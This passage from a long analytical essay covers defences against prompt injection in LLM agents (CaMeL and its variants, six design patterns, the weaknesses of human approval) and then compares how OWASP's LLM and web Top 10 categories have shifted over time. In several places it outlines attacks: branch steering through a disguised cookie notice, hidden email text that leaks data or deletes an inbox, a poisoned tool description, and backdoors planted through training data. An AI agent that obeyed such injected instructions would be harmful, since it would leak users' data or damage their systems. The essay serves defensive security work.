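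The researchers tested both versions on 949 attacked tasks per model, using AgentDojo tasks they had adapted for groups of agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every success against ordinary CaMeL came from boundary laundering. The attacks weren't very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defence. The researchers also set no policies, so the results show only how well the fixed plans worked.

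Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, criticise the policies. CaMeL checks a policy when the plan reaches a tool call, and the policy considers only that call. This makes it hard to express a rule about the order of steps, such as Dana's firm requiring a second approval before any payment:

$$\text{Always}\,(\text{paid}(\text{invoice}) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(\text{invoice}))$$

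CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every sequence of steps it could produce, then searches the map for a sequence that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends the planner a description of the problem, and the planner tries again. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it can reject safe plans.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

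An attacker who can't add a branch to an agent's plan may still be able to choose which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's plan was to click on a cookie notice if one appeared, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering". Policies are little help, because a click at certain coordinates could do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

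Shell commands are similarly open-ended. *INFUSE* (2026) tested shell tasks with a simplified control based on CaMeL's labels and policies, and the control hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The researchers didn't reproduce all of CaMeL, and they say their result doesn't apply to every version of it.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger harmful actions. They describe six design patterns for doing this.

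| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data, because the model reads none |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
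| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Change the text that the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's request into a query, then removes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query |

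CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Map-reduce suits a simpler job, such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to Dana's accountant. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly classified as an invoice and sent to the accountant, but an attacker could achieve the same result with a fake invoice.

The patterns make agents less capable. An agent that answers business questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide whether it needs another search. A chatbot with a list of permitted requests will refuse harmless ones that its developer didn't think of.

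Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email assistants to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. This seems slightly optimistic, since one of their own examples is a request to reply with whatever information the sender wants. Even if the steps are the same every time, the sender decides what the assistant searches for.

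### What these designs don't stop

If someone changes the payment terms in the firm's document store from 60 days to 10, CaMeL will retrieve the false figure, label it correctly and show it to Dana. This breaks no rule, because she asked for an answer. Meta also says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response. It describes this as a lower-consequence outcome, but that may not be true for Dana's firm if she pays a large invoice 50 days early.

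Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users must also specify and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with the access rules for Amazon's cloud. A policy that allows replies to known contacts would have allowed Dana's leak, while one that requires her approval for anything based on an outside email would interrupt her for almost every reply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

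When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on screen, and drafts are harder to check through a voice assistant.

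Suppose Dana approves 40 actions a day, or about 10,000 a year, and two of those 10,000 are attacks. Clicking "yes" without reading would be the right choice 99.98% of the time, so she would learn to do that. She would do better with fewer requests that each explain what is unusual. "This reply draws on another supplier's contract" gives her a reason to stop that "Send this email?" doesn't. CaMeL's labels contain the information for such a warning, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data this way could make human checks more effective.

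Some tasks can't be planned in advance. For example, a planner can't list the steps for installing a program if those steps are in a README it isn't allowed to read. If the developer lets it read the file, the design no longer guarantees that injected text can't change the plan. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

Planning the possible actions in advance partly solves the problem for office work. If Dana asks the assistant to deal with a supplier's request, the planner could write one branch for confirming a payment date and another for sending a copy of an invoice. The supplier's email would determine which branch runs, but it couldn't add a third. This works only when the developer or planner can foresee the reasonable requests.

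### Whether exact categories still matter

One limit can block attacks that OWASP puts under different headings. Willison's trifecta post lists 17 reports of data theft from products such as ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat between April 2023 and June 2025. He says vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. They could do this without deciding whether a flaw was prompt injection, improper output handling or sensitive information disclosure.

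CaMeL also makes the overlap between injection and poisoning less important. It treats a hostile instruction as untrusted data and keeps it away from the planner, whether the instruction arrived in today's email or has been in the document store for a year.

But different attacks still need different limits. The answers below are inferences from how the two designs work.

| Attack | Would a limit on outgoing data stop it? | Would a plan made before reading stop it? |
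|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak's image, with stolen data in its address | Yes | No, if the plan only says to display the answer |
| An email that orders the assistant to delete the inbox | No | Yes |
| An email that causes 300 invoice lookups | No | Only if the plan limits the number |
| A false payment term in the document store | No | No |
| A tool description that tells the agent to hand over a private key | Yes, if it covers data sent to tools | No, because the planner reads tool descriptions |

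A developer who thought only about stolen data would miss the middle three rows. Researchers also overlook some attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 defences and found that all of them protect integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes, and 17 also protect confidentiality. None protects availability, so none addresses attacks that slow a service down or exhaust its budget. A separate entry for unbounded consumption makes these attacks harder to overlook.

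A vulnerability's name also affects whether developers think it is their problem. Willison says that developers who take "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking often ignore it, because they don't see why a model giving out a napalm recipe should concern them. Developers who ignore prompt injection won't build any of these limits.

OWASP's categories don't always match the distinctions that matter most to a designer. Its definition of prompt injection covers both a planted email and a planted tool description, but in CaMeL the email reaches only the quarantined model, while the tool description goes straight to the planner. Poisoned training data could also affect the planner. If the planner's developer unknowingly trained it on data that planted a backdoor activated by a file path, Dana's own request could trigger it, and only a policy could then stop the malicious plan.

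## Whether web security categories are any steadier

The case for expecting the categories of attack on LLM applications to keep changing rests on four premises:

1. Any content that a model reads can carry instructions.
2. LLM applications gain new inputs and powers every year.
3. Attackers can adapt cheaply to new defences.
4. The records behind the rankings are distorted.

If the first premise is right, and an instruction can arrive by any route and cause any harm, analysts will keep filing the same attack under different headings. But the premise doesn't explain why the headings themselves change, because it was already true of GPT-3 in 2022.

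The definitions of vulnerability categories can change as LLM applications do. OWASP widened its definition of prompt injection to cover images and memory, and its definition of output handling to cover terminals, because applications had started to use all three.

The third factor could make any category named after a technique obsolete, since attackers may soon switch to another. But it also helps keep prompt injection at the top of the list, because no defence is yet good enough to move it down.

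The fourth can make the ranking less stable, but only if the distortion changes. If the share of each kind of attack missing from public records stayed the same from year to year, the ranking could be wrong every year without changing. In 2026, OWASP changed its method and started counting incidents.

Websites offer a way to test the argument. The first premise applies only to language models, and the third is much weaker for websites, because a cleverer attack doesn't get past a parameterised query. The second and fourth still apply, since websites also gain new features and the records of their flaws also have gaps. OWASP has published a Top 10 for web applications since 2003, so the list's history shows how much categories can change mainly because of those two premises.

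### Four web categories since 2004

The web list's "injection" category covers SQL injection and similar attacks on other programs that run commands. Cross-site scripting (XSS) had its own entry until 2021. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page gets a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to request an address the attacker chooses, often one that outsiders can't reach.

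| Edition | Injection | XSS | CSRF | SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 (unranked) | 6 | 4 | – | – |
| 2007 | 2 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 2010 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 8 | – |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 | Dropped | – |
| 2021 | 3 | Part of injection | Part of broken access control | 10 |
| 2025 | 5 | Part of injection | Part of broken access control | Part of broken access control |

OWASP (2004) explained that there were no reliable statistics on web flaws and that its ten numbered entries were "not in any particular order".

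Injection ranked first in three editions in a row. In 2021 it fell to third, even though OWASP had just added XSS to it, and in 2025 to fifth. In *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the security testing company NVISO attributes the decline to frameworks, the ready-made code that most websites now run on. Frameworks handle database queries and page output safely by default, so a developer almost has to make an effort to introduce SQL injection or XSS.

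This order doesn't match the number of public vulnerability records in each category. According to a blog summary of the 2025 edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), injection has the most CVE records, with more than 62,000. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things they shouldn't, ranks first with about 33,000, and supply chain failures rank third with only 11 records. Unlike web injection, prompt injection ranks first among LLM risks with very few records.

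According to *A00:2021*, a copy of OWASP's introduction to its 2021 Top 10, the project chose eight of the ten web categories by the share of tested applications with at least one instance of the flaw. It took the other two from a survey of practitioners, then ordered all ten by scores for how easily attackers can exploit the flaws and how much damage they do, not by the number of CVE records. Companies had supplied data on more than 500,000 applications, but OWASP still kept two places for the survey because it can take years to develop reliable tests for a new kind of flaw. Better incident data for LLM applications probably wouldn't end the need for votes either.

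XSS shows how a counting rule can influence a category's rank. When XSS affects a whole application, an automated tool may report thousands of instances, while a human tester usually finds three or four and stops. OWASP says these high counts are a good part of why XSS ranked so highly in many lists. In its 2017 edition, OWASP began counting affected applications instead of instances, and XSS fell from third to seventh. The new rule may not explain the whole fall, but this is a clear example of the fourth premise outside language models.

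SSRF had its own entry in only one edition of the OWASP Top 10. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) explains that practitioners had voted it first in a survey, although the data showed a relatively low incidence. OWASP hoped to merge small new entries like this into larger categories later, and SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) reported that the 2025 edition had made SSRF part of broken access control.

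That change was planned, but it still made the list's totals harder to use. In 2021 OWASP recorded 9,503 occurrences of SSRF and more than 318,000 of broken access control. Including SSRF raises the broken access control total by only about 3%, so SSRF could double or disappear without anyone noticing from the combined total. The change also affects how an analyst would label a familiar attack. In the last step of EchoLeak, a Microsoft Teams service fetched an outside address on the attacker's behalf, which is at least close to SSRF. An analyst would put that step in the tenth category of the 2021 web list but in the first category of the 2025 list.

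CSRF is the closest precedent for prompt injection's rank. Both attacks exploit a confused deputy. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007) put CSRF fifth even though it ranked 36th in the raw data, because OWASP believed it was more common than the data indicated. OWASP said much the same of prompt injection 19 years later. CSRF fell to eighth in 2013 and left the list in 2017. According to Security Innovation, it ranked 13th that year because frameworks commonly included defences against it. Prompt injection could follow the same path only if frameworks could include an equally dependable defence.

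### Disagreements about where things belong

The web list has had many of the same boundary disputes as the LLM list. The 2004 edition mixed attacks, vulnerabilities and countermeasures, and OWASP set out in 2007 to include only vulnerabilities. In December 2008, a commenter on OWASP's *Talk:Top 10 2007* (2007) pointed out that OWASP's own website classified CSRF as an attack.

Another commenter had complained in 2007 that the fourth and tenth entries described the same flaw, and that the seventh, eighth and ninth were basically one issue. Jeff Williams, one of the list's creators, replied that OWASP had deliberately split the first pair so that people would deal with both. He called the second complaint "just ridiculous". OWASP merged the successors of the eighth and ninth entries in 2013 and those of the fourth and tenth in 2017. Williams may still have been right in 2007, because splitting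 a category draws attention to both parts, but the split made flaws harder to sort.

OWASP has also tried to name categories after causes instead of symptoms. In 2021 it renamed "sensitive data exposure" to "cryptographic failures" because the old name described a broad symptom. The second entry in the 2026 LLM list, sensitive information disclosure, also names a symptom, but it would be harder to rename because most leaks from LLM applications have nothing to do with encryption and no other single cause covers them. After 22 years of revisions, OWASP still wrote in its 2025 introduction that some overlap between ten categories is basically unavoidable.

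### How far the web list moved

The calculation used for the LLM list also works for the ranks in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Between 2021 and 2025, security misconfiguration and supply chain failures each rose three places, while cryptographic failures, injection and insecure design each fell two. Four entries stayed where they were, and one was new. The nine returning entries moved 12 places in total.

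This count treats supply chain failures as the successor to "vulnerable and outdated components", as NVISO does. But OWASP counts two new categories in 2025, and supply chain failures are presumably one of them. Without them, the count is nine places for eight entries.

The table below applies the first rule to every pair of ranked editions, using the lists in OWASP's archive for the older ones. A merged entry's movement counts from the old entry whose name it kept or, if it kept none of the old names, from the higher-ranked of the old entries.

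| Editions | Years apart | Entries matched | Places moved | Places per entry | Places per entry per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 2007 to 2010 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Web, 2010 to 2013 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Web, 2013 to 2017 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Web, 2017 to 2021 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Web, 2021 to 2025 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| LLM, 2023 to 2025 | 1.25 | 8 | 18 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
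| LLM, 2025 to 2026 | 1.7 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LLM, 2023 directly to 2026 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The LLM list's entries moved about as far in each new edition as the web list's did from 2017 to 2021. But the LLM editions came out closer together, so the LLM entries moved between two and six times as fast per year.

The last row is the fairest comparison because it skips the 2025 edition and covers three years, the same gap as between some web editions. OWASP's web entries moved about one place each over gaps of that length, compared with three for the LLM entries, so more frequent publishing does not fully explain why the LLM entries move faster.

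The web list's history weakens the claim that the nature of language models makes categories unstable. Web categories split, merged and changed rank for two decades, even though databases can keep commands separate from data. New features and imperfect records are enough to cause a lot of change. The LLM list has changed faster, which may be due to the nature of language models, how quickly people are adopting them, or OWASP's new ranking method.

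### Objections to the argument

Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, so the argument that ranks keep changing should make an exception for first place, at least for now. Web injection also led three editions in a row before it fell, so a run of three doesn't guarantee that prompt injection will stay first. But web injection fell after developers got reliable defences, which they still lack against prompt injection. The category's definition has changed, though. Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP removed the requirement that an attacker be involved.

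A different objection is that much of the change is only renaming. In Avast's *Here are OWASP's top 10 vulnerabilities in 2021*, Williams says "not much has changed" in the actual exploits over the years. Some of the web list's history supports him. OWASP (2004) matched nine of its entries to ones from 2003, and six of them had new names. Most of the changes were trivial, such as "unvalidated parameters" becoming "unvalidated input".

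Other new names came with new definitions. "Vulnerable and outdated components" became "software supply chain failures" in 2025, and the entry now also covers the systems that companies use to build and distribute software. NVISO notes that this makes little practical difference to an outside tester, who will still check for outdated libraries. It makes a large difference to whoever runs the build system, whose work the category now covers. The LLM list also broadened a category when it replaced "model denial of service" with "unbounded consumption", which includes runaway costs that no attacker caused.

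A new list might also be expected to change more than an old one. In 2007, OWASP dropped four of the ten entries on its 2004 web list outright, including denial of service and buffer overflows. By that measure, the LLM list has been fairly stable, losing only two headings in its first three years.

The web list didn't settle with age. Its categories moved most between 2017 and 2021, when the list was already more than 14 years old. Misconfiguration was the last entry in 2004, disappeared in 2007, returned at sixth in 2010 and was second by 2025. Categories did become less likely to disappear as the list aged, because they became broader. According to NVISO, OWASP last removed a category in 2017 and has since made room for new ones by merging old ones. Half of the categories now cover more than 30 CWE entries each. The LLM list may be starting to broaden in the same way, since OWASP put new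 risks into existing entries in 2026 and removed nothing. If so, the list would look steadier even though its definitions kept widening.

The last objection is that a list meant to direct attention ought to change. OWASP warned readers in its *Top 10 2010* (2010) that the list "will continue to change". The objection holds for the list's own purpose, because a ranking that stayed the same while developers connected models to email and payments would be useless.

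Changes to the web list cause trouble when people use it for something other than its intended purpose. By 2010 the payment card industry's security standard referred to it. The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years* reports that bug bounty platforms use the list to decide which flaws to fix immediately or reward more highly. A company that pays by category may change its rewards when OWASP merges two entries, even if the flaws are just as serious as before.

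NVISO considers it a mistake to order a security test "according to the Top 10". OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard for testing because it contains specific requirements that a tester can check. With a separate standard for testing, OWASP can change the Top 10 without changing what every tester has to do. People who count or compare attacks similarly need labels that keep their meaning when the ranking changes.

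### Sorting by goal, technique or weakness

Three other schemes might provide such labels. The first, from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report's index groups attacks mainly by goal: making a system unavailable, making it behave wrongly (an "integrity violation"), exposing private information, or misusing the system.

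One attack can appear under several goals. Prompt injection appears under all four as NISTAML.018. Indirect prompt injection has its own number, NISTAML.015, and appears under every goal except misuse, presumably because misuse means a user getting around a model's restrictions, whereas in indirect injection the user is usually the victim. NIST can therefore record the difference between Dana's incident and a typical jailbreak without deciding whether "prompt injection" should cover both.

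The index isn't entirely consistent. Besides the four goals, it has a heading for supply chain attacks, which are a route of entry rather than a goal. It also gives model poisoning three different numbers, depending on the heading. In June 2025, NIST announced that the page where the index begins contains an error and promised to correct it in a later version. The scheme is also still changing. The 2025 edition, which includes a section on agents, replaced one that Vassilev and colleagues published the year before.

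NIST's scheme covers less than OWASP's list because it excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccurate answers. It therefore leaves out most of what OWASP calls misinformation, as well as the case of the log file that happened to contain a dangerous instruction.

The second scheme, MITRE ATLAS, is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and SC Media lists it among the nine frameworks in OWASP's 2026 mapping. ATLAS separates tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) from techniques (how they do it). The third scheme, CWE, classifies developers' mistakes.

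The table uses Dana's leak to show which labels stay the same when the attack changes. The first row is the original incident, and each other row changes one detail. The labels are inferred from how the three schemes work.

| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email leaks the prices | Indirect prompt injection, exposing private information | Technique: indirect prompt injection. Tactic: getting data out | CWE-1427 |
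| A voice message carries the instruction instead | Same | Same, though ATLAS might add a variant of the technique | Same |
| The hidden text orders the assistant to delete the inbox | Same attack, different goal | Same technique, different tactic | Same |
| Someone has trained a backdoor into the model, and the supplier's name triggers the leak | Backdoor poisoning, same goal | Different technique, same tactic | A different weakness |

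A label for the attacker's goal still applies when the technique is new, because people were stealing data long before language models existed, but it does little to help a developer choose a repair. The CWE label still applies when the kind of input or the goal is new, as long as the developer's mistake is the same. Technique labels are the most likely to need additions as attackers invent methods, although a broad one such as "indirect prompt injection" can last a long time. None of the labels stays the same in every case, so an analyst who wants to compare attacks over several years should record more than one.

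MITRE has also kept CWE numbers separate from rankings. Its *2009 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Programming Errors* (2009) listed CWE-89 as "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure". MITRE (2011) renamed it "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command" and ranked it first. The number stayed the same, so older records didn't need new labels. OWASP bases codes such as "LLM06" on rank, so older records may need new labels when the ranking changes.

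The same separation protected records of SSRF. MITRE lists the weakness as CWE-918 and OWASP's 2021 heading separately as 1356. In *OWASP Top Ten 2021 Category A10:2021*, MITRE prohibits analysts from using 1356 to label real flaws. A record filed under CWE-918 in 2022 was therefore still correct after OWASP moved SSRF into broken access control.

CWE numbers are fixed, but Nong and colleagues found that people still disagree about which one to use, even for ordinary software flaws. Microsoft also changed EchoLeak's CWE number, though anyone can see the change in the record's history.
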